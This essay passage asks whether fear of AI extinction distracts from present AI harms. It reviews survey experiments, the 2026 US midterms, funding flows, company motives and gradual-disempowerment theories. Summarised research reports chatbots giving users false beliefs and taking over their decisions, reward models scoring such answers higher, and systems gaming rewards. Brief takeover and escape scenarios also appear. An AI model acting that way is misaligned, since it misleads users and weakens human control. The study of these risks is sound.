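Their best evidence comes from two politicians, neither of whom acted as if fear of extinction had distracted him from AI's other harms. Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, signed several bills on deepfakes and similar problems, but vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest models, partly because it overlooked smaller, specialised models that might be just as disruptive. President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, disinformation, fraud and lost jobs.

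They are less convincing on companies. One of their examples is that Google's chief executive called biased and historically inaccurate pictures from the company's Gemini model "unacceptable" and took the feature offline. Another is a complaint by OpenAI whistleblowers that the company used restrictive agreements to keep staff from alerting regulators to safety risks. But a company can fix an embarrassing product in public, keep its employees quiet, and still prefer to discuss the distant future with legislators.

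Their evidence on this point is also out of date. *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* (Lennard, 2026) describes how Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk all called for slower AI development in September 2026 and cited existential risk. Executives do now talk about future catastrophe, whatever their reasons.

Swoboda and colleagues reject the second premise because attention is not always zero-sum. Someone who starts to worry about the worst that AI could do may then notice its lesser harms. They accept that some trade-offs are real. For example, a person worried about bias might want developers to clean their training data, while a person worried about losing control of AI might think this achieves nothing.

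They conclude that the argument is largely unsupported, not that it is false. One of them, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which organised a 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in AI development. He therefore has a stake in the answer, though readers can check the reasoning for themselves.

### What headlines do to people's opinions

The best direct test of the effect on public opinion is Hoes and Gilardi (2025), *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. The two University of Zurich political scientists ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people, each of whom took part in only one. The first experiment had 3,000 American participants, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans.

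Each participant in the three main groups read five news headlines with short introductory texts. One group read only about existential threats from AI, another only about its immediate harms, and a third only about its benefits. A control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi took real headlines and had ChatGPT rewrite them in the style of the New York Times so that differences in tone would not affect the results.

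Participants then rated statements about existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. The ratings covered three things:

- capability, meaning how likely AI is to cause a problem or be able to cause it
- likelihood, meaning how likely the outcome is within ten years
- impact, meaning how much the outcome would matter if it happened.

In the first experiment, Hoes and Gilardi asked only about capability. They then realised that this question might mix up likelihood and impact, so they asked about those two separately in the second experiment and about all three in the third.

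The existential headlines did make people more worried about existential risk, raising ratings of AI's capability to cause it by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. The next table shows how the same headlines affected ratings of immediate harms, the subject of the distraction hypothesis. The P value is the probability of getting a result at least as large as the one measured if the headlines had no effect. The P values here are corrected because Hoes and Gilardi tested 69 hypotheses, and some would probably look significant by luck.

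| Rating of immediate harms | Earlier experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Capability (1 to 5) | +0.18 (P below 0.01) | +0.12 (P = 0.22) |
| Likelihood (1 to 10) | +0.36 (P = 0.37) | +0.07 (P = 0.71) |
| Impact (1 to 10) | −0.42 (P = 0.051) | +0.11 (P = 0.67) |

Five of the six figures are positive, the opposite of what the hypothesis predicts, though only one of those five is statistically significant. The sixth, a fall of 0.42 points in the second experiment, narrowly misses statistical significance at the usual 0.05 threshold. The fall makes some psychological sense, because a biased hiring system may seem less serious to someone who has just read about the end of humanity.

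That fall did not reappear in the third experiment, which deserves more weight because it had more participants and each of them rated every statement, while people in the second rated only one statement of each kind. But it had no British participants, so it cannot rule out an effect among British people. Hoes and Gilardi's title therefore slightly overstates their finding. In the text they say, more carefully, that they found no consistent evidence of distraction.

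Participants also started out more worried about immediate harms than about existential catastrophe. In the third experiment, they rated AI as more capable of causing immediate harms and thought these harms more likely. They rated the impact of the two as about equally large, which is strange if one of the outcomes is human extinction. Perhaps they found extinction hard to take seriously, or perhaps such ratings work poorly for extreme outcomes.

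The experiments have more important limits. Participants read a handful of headlines once, while the public has been hearing about extinction for years. The samples date from early 2024, before AI agents or the scare of 2026. The experiments also measured opinions rather than how people divide limited attention or money. A participant could give every risk the highest rating, but an editor who puts a story about extinction on the front page has to leave another story off it.

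Researchers could test this better by following people for months while varying the news they see, then asking them to divide a fixed sum between causes. They could also count articles. If stories about biased or intrusive AI became rarer whenever extinction was in the news, while stories about other technologies did not, that would be good evidence that coverage of extinction displaces coverage of present harms.

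### An election after a scare

The events of late 2026 are a harder test than a few headlines. In September Jacob Coxon, who had just left Anthropic, warned that AI could kill everyone. His warning was so prominent that Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, complained only that he had not explained what people should do about it. Marcus (2026), a long-standing critic of the AI industry, called him "the media darling of the moment" in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*. Marcus thinks AI is already doing harm and that constant attention to doomsday has made matters worse. If such attention drives out other concerns, the American elections two months later were a good place to look for the effect.

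Candidates in the 2026 midterms mostly campaigned on issues other than transformative AI. The law firm WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) describes AI as a newly prominent issue and lists three worries that candidates of both parties raised: job losses, electricity bills that voters linked to data centres, and the safety of children who use chatbots. All three are present harms, or at least harms that people believe are already happening.

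*The AI Election* (2026), by the campaign group Tech Oversight, covers 136 races for Congress or state governor in which campaigns ran advertisements about technology companies. The most common themes were the cost of living and corruption. Some candidates called for a pause on data centres or accused insurers of using AI to refuse health care, and some warned about AI's dangers in general. Between 2020 and 2024, by the group's count, Democrats and their allies ran only two advertisements that mentioned Big Tech.

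This count cannot show that candidates preferred to campaign on present harms rather than extinction. Tech Oversight searched for phrases such as "data center", "Big Tech" and "kids online", so it would have found an advertisement about extinction only if the advertisement also used one of its search phrases. The search also went back to July, before the September scare. The group wants Democrats to campaign on these issues, so it has a reason to present them as popular.

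Votes on specific proposals are better evidence. Adam Mills (2026), in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*, reports that the side opposing data centres won 40 of 41 local ballot measures. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, thinks anger about data centres also helped Democrats in important races. Voters had heard throughout the autumn that AI might kill them, and they still turned out to vote on data centres in their own areas.

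How much AI mattered to the overall result depends on the question pollsters asked:

- In a New York Times/Siena poll that let people name any issue, under 0.5 percent gave AI or data centres as the most important one, according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *Was this the AI election?*.
- The Republican pollster Brent Buchanan found that AI came last among the things that drove people's votes, at 1 percent.
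- In an NBC exit poll, 56 percent called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor, according to Gage (2026), in *The AI factions*.

These results are compatible, because people can care about AI without it being their top concern. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, concludes that AI did not decide people's votes outside certain local races and ballot measures. None of the three polls separates present harms from future ones, so some of the 56 percent may have had extinction in mind.

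There are signs that the fears reinforced one another. Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford, said at a Newsweek event after the election that public warnings from AI executives about job losses and other risks had added to people's anxieties. Andrew Mamo, who advised several campaigns, said voters felt that the world was moving faster and slipping out of their control, rather than being angry about one specific thing AI was doing. If he is right, many voters do not separate their fears about extinction from their worries about electricity bills, and a warning about one could easily make them more worried about the other.

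The election is therefore fairly strong evidence against the claim that fear of extinction takes up all the attention. It is weaker evidence against the claim that this fear takes up some of it, because nobody knows what candidates would have discussed otherwise. The harms that got attention were also ones that affect a great many voters. WilmerHale did not mention biased decisions about loans, housing or bail among the main themes. If another issue displaced these, it was probably the price of electricity rather than fear of extinction.

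### Hearings and laws

Legislators have a limited number of days in session, so the zero-sum assumption is more plausible for them than for the public. The evidence is mixed. At the United Kingdom's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, three of the four discussions of risk were on topics related to existential risk, and only one was on democracy, human rights and fairness. The organisers said that existing international and domestic processes were better suited to current harms. That may be true, but their statement is weak evidence because organisers would probably say the same if the critics were right.

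In October 2026 the Super Intelligence Force, a new government body in the United States, held its first meeting. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that the force commissioned a study of AI risk in cybersecurity, biosecurity and the control of models. That list does not include bias, jobs or children. In the same week, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI, claiming that ChatGPT harms minors. Different parts of government were dealing with different problems, and there is no sign that the states' lawsuit depended on federal action.

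WilmerHale expects the Congress that meets in January 2027 to hold hearings on chip exports, military uses of AI, cyberattacks and how companies test their models. It also expects questions about bias, especially in models whose answers match the views of foreign governments. This is different from the discrimination that Buolamwini and Gebru study, so a critic could fairly reply that "bias" is still on the agenda but no longer refers to the people harmed by it.

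Researchers could usefully test whether concern about transformative AI draws attention away from present harms by counting the new Congress's hearings, staff and passed bills for each kind of harm and comparing them with earlier years. The strongest evidence that it does would be a bill on, say, automated hiring that lost its place in committee to a bill on catastrophic risk. A single law that covered both because concern about catastrophe had brought in extra votes would be the best evidence against it.

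### Where the money would have come from

Swoboda and colleagues rely on Erich Grunewald for evidence on whether concern about transformative AI diverts money from present harms. In 2023, Grunewald gathered evidence on policy, online searches and grants. The evidence is thin, but it is some of the earliest on the distraction hypothesis.

Grant figures are the most relevant evidence. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League 570,000 dollars over five years, or 114,000 dollars a year. In August 2023, a few months after extinction first became front-page news, it gave the League another 1.33 million dollars over three years, or about 443,000 dollars a year. Ford's support for the Distributed AI Research Institute, which Gebru founded, rose from about 333,000 dollars a year to 550,000. In November 2023 ten American foundations announced more than 200 million dollars for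 work on current harms, but did not say over what period.

So the organisations that critics would expect to suffer were still raising money, and some were raising more than before. But foundations take months to decide on a grant and longer to change their priorities, so August 2023 was probably too early to see an effect. The list also doesn't show any organisation's full income. In 2021 the MacArthur Foundation had given Gebru's institute a million dollars for two years, and a larger grant from Ford would not have made up for losing that.

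Google searches for "algorithmic bias", "AI ethics" and several of the best-known critics mostly rose or held steady after the risk of extinction from AI became news in the spring of 2023. In a simple statistical model of those searches, interest in existential risk was associated with slightly more interest in the Algorithmic Justice League and slightly less in copyright, with no clear effect for most topics. But ChatGPT had made people more curious about everything to do with AI at the same time, so interest in bias could have risen and still been lower than it would have been without the extinction coverage.

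All this evidence predates the surge in safety funding since 2024, and the gap between funding for safety and for work on present harms is now very large. The Ford grant to the Algorithmic Justice League was less than a hundredth of what Resolution, the new alignment organisation, received. But the gap doesn't show that safety funding came at the expense of work on present harms, because that depends on what the donors would otherwise have done with the money.

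Work on AI safety and work on AI's present harms seem on the whole to draw on different donors, so they are less likely to compete directly for grants than critics suppose. If Coefficient Giving gave less to AI safety, the money would more likely go to malaria prevention or chicken welfare than to audits of hiring software. Donors who work at AI companies might keep their money or give it to other causes that effective altruists favour. The Ford and MacArthur foundations have long supported civil rights work and have never been much involved in work on extinction risk. Safety funding may still leave some people worse off, but they could well be people who needed bed nets rather than people harmed by current AI systems.

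Political money shows a similar split. Gage divides the people trying to influence AI policy into six factions, and finds that committees focused on AI had spent $72.3 million on the 2026 elections by early November. Of that, $27.9 million came from groups that want less regulation. The other $44.4 million came from AI safety groups and "AI populists", who campaign against the power of AI companies and are funded by technology workers, teachers' unions and Democratic donors. The AI ethics faction spent nothing. But some of the populists' themes, such as who controls AI and who pays for it, are close to those of AI ethics, and the populists found their own donors in the same months that safety groups raised record sums.

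A proper test would follow individual donors over time. The critics would be right about money if foundations that used to fund work on bias had moved their grants to alignment, but wrong if the growth in alignment funding came from new donors and existing grants for present harms held steady, however large the gap between the two fields became. Researchers would also need to track where people work, because a graduate who goes into alignment research cannot spend those years auditing welfare systems.

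### Do companies gain from talk of catastrophe?

Lennard argues that, whatever executives really believe, talk of existential risk is convenient for them because it lets them avoid addressing the harms their products already cause. She also finds the timing suspicious, since the September warnings came as people across the political spectrum were turning against data centres and some schools were banning AI from classrooms. The science writer Philip Ball goes further in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, describing the extinction story as one that the industry has imposed on everyone else. He adds in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* (2026) that working in the industry makes people less reliable guides to the future.

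The companies and investors who most dislike rules mostly don't warn of catastrophe, as we would expect them to if such warnings were a good way to avoid regulation. Leading the Future, a political committee, started with more than $100 million from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, the investor Ron Conway and Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI. According to Hashim and Irwin, its aim was to discourage politicians from regulating AI. Its supporters talk about abundance and competition with China, and they want a single federal law to override state laws. Anthropic, which talks about catastrophe more than any other large developer, gave $40 million to a group that wants binding rules for the most advanced AI companies.

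The industry is therefore divided. Bond and McDaniel (2026), in *AI and tech are trying to influence the midterm elections*, attribute the heavy spending to that division, with each side promoting its own vision of the future. This does not fit the simplest version of the charge, that companies in general spread fear to keep regulators away. Some companies have even used the distraction argument themselves, and it suits any company that wants no rules for its next model. When Nick Clegg was president of global affairs at Meta, he said that current problems with AI deserved full attention and was sceptical about speculative predictions.

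Gebru's narrower claim holds up better on this test. She says companies want to replace liability under existing laws with rules they help to write, which she calls regulatory capture. A company can support binding rules for that reason, especially if it can afford to comply and its smaller rivals can't. Leading the Future's backers also say regulation protects established companies, but they conclude there should be less of it, while Gebru wants courts and regulators to use the laws they already have.

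OpenAI's leaders do not appear to follow a single strategy. Altman warned of existential risk in September, when Brockman and his wife had already put $25 million of their own money into the campaign against regulation. Altman and Brockman may simply disagree, but a critic could reasonably point out that OpenAI benefits if the warning leads to voluntary standards and the donation helps prevent compulsory ones.

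Whatever the motive, frightening people has not obviously helped AI companies commercially. Lennard herself notes that their shares had fallen during the September warnings. The lawsuit by the eight attorneys general came a few weeks later and relied on consumer protection law, so existing laws still applied to OpenAI. Swoboda and colleagues had expected that frightening people on purpose would be risky for a company, because a frightened public is likely to demand more rules now.

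Internal messages, which lawsuits sometimes reveal, would be the most direct evidence of motive. Without them, lobbying records would help. If a company that warns of extinction also supported a federal safety law that would cancel state laws on children's chatbots or discrimination, that would be strong evidence for Gebru's explanation. If the company instead asked for new rules on catastrophic risk without seeking to change existing liability, her explanation would look much less likely.

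### Do people harmed today come first?

Some people, such as Meredith Whittaker, who runs the messaging service Signal, would give present harms priority even if talk of extinction took no attention or money away from them. In an interview quoted in the blog post *Meredith Whittaker on AI doomerism*, she says AI already threatens or shapes the lives of low-wage workers, Black people, women, disabled people and many others. She argues that waiting for a threat that also reaches the most privileged person in the world implies that harm to everyone else does not matter until then.

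The claim that present harms should take priority is a moral one, and no survey or list of grants could refute it. One reason to accept it is that present harms are often wrongs. When an insurer uses faulty software to refuse someone treatment, it gains by harming that person. Many people think stopping such a wrong should come before producing a somewhat larger benefit elsewhere. Another reason is that the people who suffer most from current AI tend to be badly off already, and helping someone who has little may matter more than helping someone who has plenty.

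The usual reply is that a catastrophe would also kill the people AI already harms, so preventing one does not sacrifice people alive today for future generations. Whittaker's criticism is fair to anyone who ignored AI's harms until they seemed likely to reach people like themselves, but less fair to someone who has compared the two dangers and thinks additional money should go to the larger one, however uncertain it is.

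How much priority she has in mind makes a big difference. Suppose a funder gives ten times as much weight to saving a disadvantaged person from a harm that is already happening as to saving an expected life through safety work. If safety work saves an expected life for 25,000 dollars, as in the earlier worked example, the funder should choose a project on present harms if it saves a life for less than 250,000 dollars, and safety work if the project costs more than that per life. Few people believe in absolute priority, which would mean spending nothing on prevention while any present harm remained. By the same reasoning, nobody should prepare for the next pandemic until every current patient had recovered.

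Priorities can also depend on who is responsible for a harm. A company that sells a biased system has a duty to the people it harms, and a court does not weigh their claim against the risk of extinction before awarding damages. Someone can consistently believe that the company and its regulators should put these victims first, and that a donor with no part in the harm would do more good by funding safety research.

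## Can the same work address present harms and transformative AI?

If the same work could help both the people AI harms now and those it might harm later, it would matter less which group takes priority. Researchers usually sort these harms into "near-term" and "long-term" problems, which makes them seem to compete.

### What the two labels mix together

Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, found that these labels combine four separate questions about a problem:

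- Does it come from the AI we have now or from much more advanced AI?
- Will its effects appear soon or far in the future?
- Do researchers understand it well, or is it speculative?
- How large could the harm be?

Prunkl and Whittlestone use four scales: capabilities, impacts, certainty and extremity. A problem can fall anywhere on each. Biased software in use today, for example, could entrench inequality for generations, which makes it near-term in capabilities but long-term in impacts. They worried that researchers were neglecting such problems because neither "near-term" nor "long-term" fits them.

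Even writers who want to reconcile the two camps have confused timing with certainty. In a 2019 article that Prunkl and Whittlestone quote, Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh describe near-term challenges as "immediate", with "fairly clear players and parameters", and longer-term concerns as "less certain". But some present problems, such as people's relationships with chatbots, are also poorly understood.

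The confusion also leads people to misunderstand what they disagree about. In 2016 the computer scientist Oren Etzioni argued that superintelligence was no threat, citing a survey in which experts did not expect it soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom's case for worrying did not assume it would come soon. Prunkl and Whittlestone think the real disagreement was about how important and how tractable early work would be.

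The labels "near-term" and "long-term" have also become less accurate. Some forecasters now expect AI to surpass the best human researchers in 2027, so a "long-term" risk could arrive while today's "near-term" harms continue.

### A problem that fits neither label

Research on how chatbots affect people's control over their own lives is hard to classify. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used an automated, privacy-preserving tool to analyse 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude. They looked for conversations in which Claude could give users false beliefs, make moral judgements for them, or take over decisions that ought to reflect their own values. In some, Claude wrote complete romantic messages that users seemed to send unchanged.

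Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a serious risk of false beliefs, appeared in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. But at a rate of one in 1,000, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have 100,000 such cases daily.

| Scale | Where this problem falls |
|---|---|
| Capabilities | Near end: chatbots already in use |
| Impacts | Both ends: some users soon regretted what they had sent, but the effects of repeated use could build up over years |
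| Certainty | Middle: researchers can count worrying conversations but usually cannot see what users did afterwards |
| Extremity | Usually small for one person, but potentially very large if whole societies hand over their judgement |

Users gave the worrying conversations more approval than average. Developers often train chatbots on people's ratings, so they may be rewarding the harmful behaviour. Sharma and colleagues also tested a model that developers could use to score answers during training. It was meant to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, but sometimes gave the more disempowering answer a higher score.

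A method for training AI to serve people's lasting interests would help vulnerable users now. It would also be progress on the problem of systems gaming their rewards, which worried Karnofsky in 2016. However, a method that works on chatbots may fail on much more capable systems.

### How smaller harms could add up to a catastrophe

Some researchers think present harms could themselves grow into an existential catastrophe. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, contrasts "decisive" risk, where a superintelligent system causes a sudden disaster, with "accumulative" risk, which develops in four steps:

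1. Many different AI systems cause separate, limited problems.
2. Each problem spreads through the institutions connected to it.
3. The problems make one another worse. For example, surveillance provokes resistance, and governments respond with more surveillance.
4. Society gradually loses its ability to correct itself, until a shock that it could once have survived causes an irreversible collapse.

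Her illustration is set in 2040. Fake content has made reasoned public debate almost impossible, automation has eliminated nearly 40 percent of pre-2025 jobs, and few people trust their governments. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts electricity across three continents. Markets crash and riots break out. Governments are too distrusted and too busy with domestic problems to cooperate, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

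The main objection is that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity or its capacity to recover. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, so a local crisis can quickly become global, as COVID-19 did. Interconnection explains why a collapse would spread, but not why it would be permanent. The world economy recovered from the pandemic within a few years. Her argument is therefore better support for a risk of global catastrophe than for a risk of existential catastrophe, and she allows for that weaker interpretation.

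The weaker version of the argument supports the same practical conclusion. Protecting power grids, limiting fraud and helping displaced workers would all be useful now, and each would also help stop present harms from leading to larger ones. Kasirzadeh recommends a network of regulators who monitor different sectors and share their findings, with central oversight of the most advanced AI.

### Losing influence without a takeover

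In the second account there may be no collapse at all. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could lose control of society through ordinary competition, even if no AI system ever tried to seize power. Their reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. Economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well at present. People steer them deliberately, by voting and choosing what to buy, and these systems also depend on human work and thought.
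2. As AI becomes better and cheaper than people, competition pushes firms and governments to use it instead.
3. Institutions that need people less have less reason to serve them. A state that lives on taxes from AI profits, for example, can more easily ignore its citizens than one that taxes their wages.
4. Losses in one area cause losses in others. Companies can turn economic power into favourable laws, and those laws can make them richer.
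5. People eventually have too little influence to reverse the process, and perhaps too little to secure what they need to survive.

The last step is a form of lock-in. Making each AI system obey its owner would not be enough to prevent it, because every company's AI could follow that company's instructions while the economy as a whole served people less and less.

Chatbot users who hand over their decisions may be an early, small version of gradual disempowerment. Sharma and colleagues expect people to compete first against teams of humans and AI. If those teams win because they are faster, while their human members exercise little judgement, important work could drift away from human values before AI replaces anyone. Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud helped write both this study and *Gradual Disempowerment*, so the link is partly an extension of their own theory.

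The main objection is that some people will still own capital and receive a large income from it. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* makes this point while accepting that people will stop earning wages. This is a good reply to the claim that humanity as a whole would become powerless, but it is much less reassuring for most people, because the post also predicts that the owners will be a small fraction of humanity. The owners' income would also depend on states continuing to protect their property, and without wages they would have little else to rely on.

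Another hope is that everyone could have a loyal AI representative. *Individual AI representatives don’t solve Gradual Disempowerement* agrees that this would help a little, but argues that states and corporations also pursue goals of their own. If they had equally capable AI, individuals might have no more power relative to them than before.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises both accounts for including only feedback that makes the danger worse. People also notice what is happening and organise against it, as they did in the local votes against data centres in November 2026. His criticism is slightly too strong, since Kasirzadeh allows for partial recoveries, but resistance has little chance of changing the outcome in either account. Resistance would not necessarily make the world safer, either. Jedlička thinks conflict over the expected arrival of advanced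 AI could itself cause some of the greatest disruption.

### How often the two fields discuss each other

If present harms can grow into catastrophes, AI safety researchers should have a lot to discuss with AI ethics researchers, who focus on injustice and harm from systems in use. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, examined 3,555 papers, about half from each field. They took the ethics papers from that field's two main conferences. Safety has no equivalent conference, so they added work from 35 laboratories and individuals to a collection they had made earlier.

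A language model, GPT-6 Luna, scored each paper from 1 to 4 on two scales. Engagement measured how much a paper discussed the other field's positions or the tension between the fields. Integration measured how much it combined the two fields' concerns or methods. Scores of 3 and 4 counted as high. The papers were sorted into four groups based on these scores, excluding 19 whose full text was not online.

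| Group | Engagement | Integration | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | Low | Low | 3,373 (95.4%) |
| Compartmentalised coexistence | Low | High | 72 |
| Critical bridging, which seeks common ground | High | High | 59 |
| Radical confrontation | High | Low | 32 |

The 72 coexisting papers put the two fields' concerns side by side but hardly discussed what each field thinks of the other's, so even their high integration scores reflect little cooperation.

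The 95.4 percent figure is less worrying than it sounds, because a paper on how AI handles unusual data counts as disengaged even if both fields could use its method, though there is no particular reason for it to discuss their dispute. Few papers were confrontational, which suggests that open hostility is rare in formal research, but the study left out social media and web forums, where people argue more freely.

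Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that both fields already study these problems:

- explaining how AI systems reach their decisions
- specifying correctly what a system should do
- unreliable tests and results that others cannot reproduce
- weak governance
- secrecy about training data
- systems that fail when conditions change
- deliberate misuse.

Both fields also try to find out what people value and build those values into AI. Testing may be the most promising area for joint work. Ethics researchers complain that many tests never define what they are meant to measure. Safety researchers have found that a tool for detecting whether a model represents a sentence as true may be responding to something else, such as the word "not". Better tests would help people audit hiring systems and check models for dangerous abilities.

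Much safety research already concerns existing systems. *AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) reviewed 383 safety papers, most of them peer-reviewed, and found that the largest group dealt with errors caused by noisy or unusual data. The review probably undercounts work on existential risk, much of which appears in preprints and on forums.

### How reliable is the classification?

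Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh checked the language model's scores for 272 papers against their own scores. Agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is no better than chance, 1 is perfect), was initially only 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration. They then read the model's explanations and changed their own scores where they found its reasons convincing. This raised agreement to 0.68 and 0.62, but the higher figures are not an independent check of the model's scores.

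The exact sizes of the small groups are also uncertain, because the researchers checked only 100 randomly chosen papers from the disengaged group. If 2 percent of that group belonged elsewhere, about 67 papers would change groups, more than the total number of bridging papers. The broad result is much more certain, because engagement would still be uncommon at any plausible error rate.

*Mind the Gap!* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) also found a divide in who works with whom. Across 6,442 papers from 12 conferences, 83.1 percent of collaborations stayed within one field. Five percent of papers accounted for more than 85 percent of the links between the fields, so many of those links could be lost if a few people left. The study sorted papers by keyword, and 9.5 percent contained terms from both fields. Sharing vocabulary is much more common than discussing each other's arguments.

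### A funding call for global health and poverty

Funders can also connect the two aims directly. In 2026 Coefficient Giving announced a funding call worth 10 to 30 million dollars for work on global health and poverty as AI advances. Poverty and disease are present problems, and the progress of AI is a new reason to rethink how to tackle them. Using AI to improve malaria diagnosis, for example, would help patients even if transformative AI never came.

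The call fits the broad meaning of transformative AI better than it fits the case for safety. Spreading AI's benefits to poor countries could affect how a transformation turns out for billions of people, but it would do little to stop an AI system from escaping its developers' control. The sum is only 1 to 3 percent of what Coefficient Giving expected to commit to technical safety and related work in 2026. If the funder would have spent the money on global health anyway, the call will change the kind of help poor people receive more than the amount.

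### Where the aims conflict

Some measures help with only one of these problems. A right to appeal when software denies someone welfare benefits could help that person a great deal, but it offers almost no protection against a hostile superintelligence. Research on AI systems that rewrite themselves does little for people turned down by a landlord's screening software today.

Safeguards can also work against each other. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh cite research showing that methods for reducing toxic language can make a model more biased against marginalised groups, and a proof that training a model to be both robust and private is harder than achieving either alone. None of the 59 bridging papers addressed robustness to errors and attacks, compared with about a fifth of the disengaged papers. Researchers have therefore hardly begun to study such conflicts across the two fields.

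Open models create another conflict because they limit the power of a few large companies but are also available to criminals. Better security can reduce this conflict without removing it.

The hardest conflict is over limited money, staff and political effort. Suppose a researcher could produce 10 units of benefit by specialising in either present harms or transformative AI, or 6 units for each through a joint project. A funder who cares equally about both aims should choose the joint project, which produces 12 units. But a funder who gives one aim more than 1.5 times the weight of the other should pay the researcher to specialise in it.

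If the joint project produced 9 units for each aim, specialising would make sense only for a funder who gave one aim more than nine times the weight of the other. Joint work therefore appeals to people with strong priorities only when it takes very little away from their main aim. Better tests may often meet that condition. Supporters of a measure that serves only one aim still have to argue that it deserves the money more than the alternatives.
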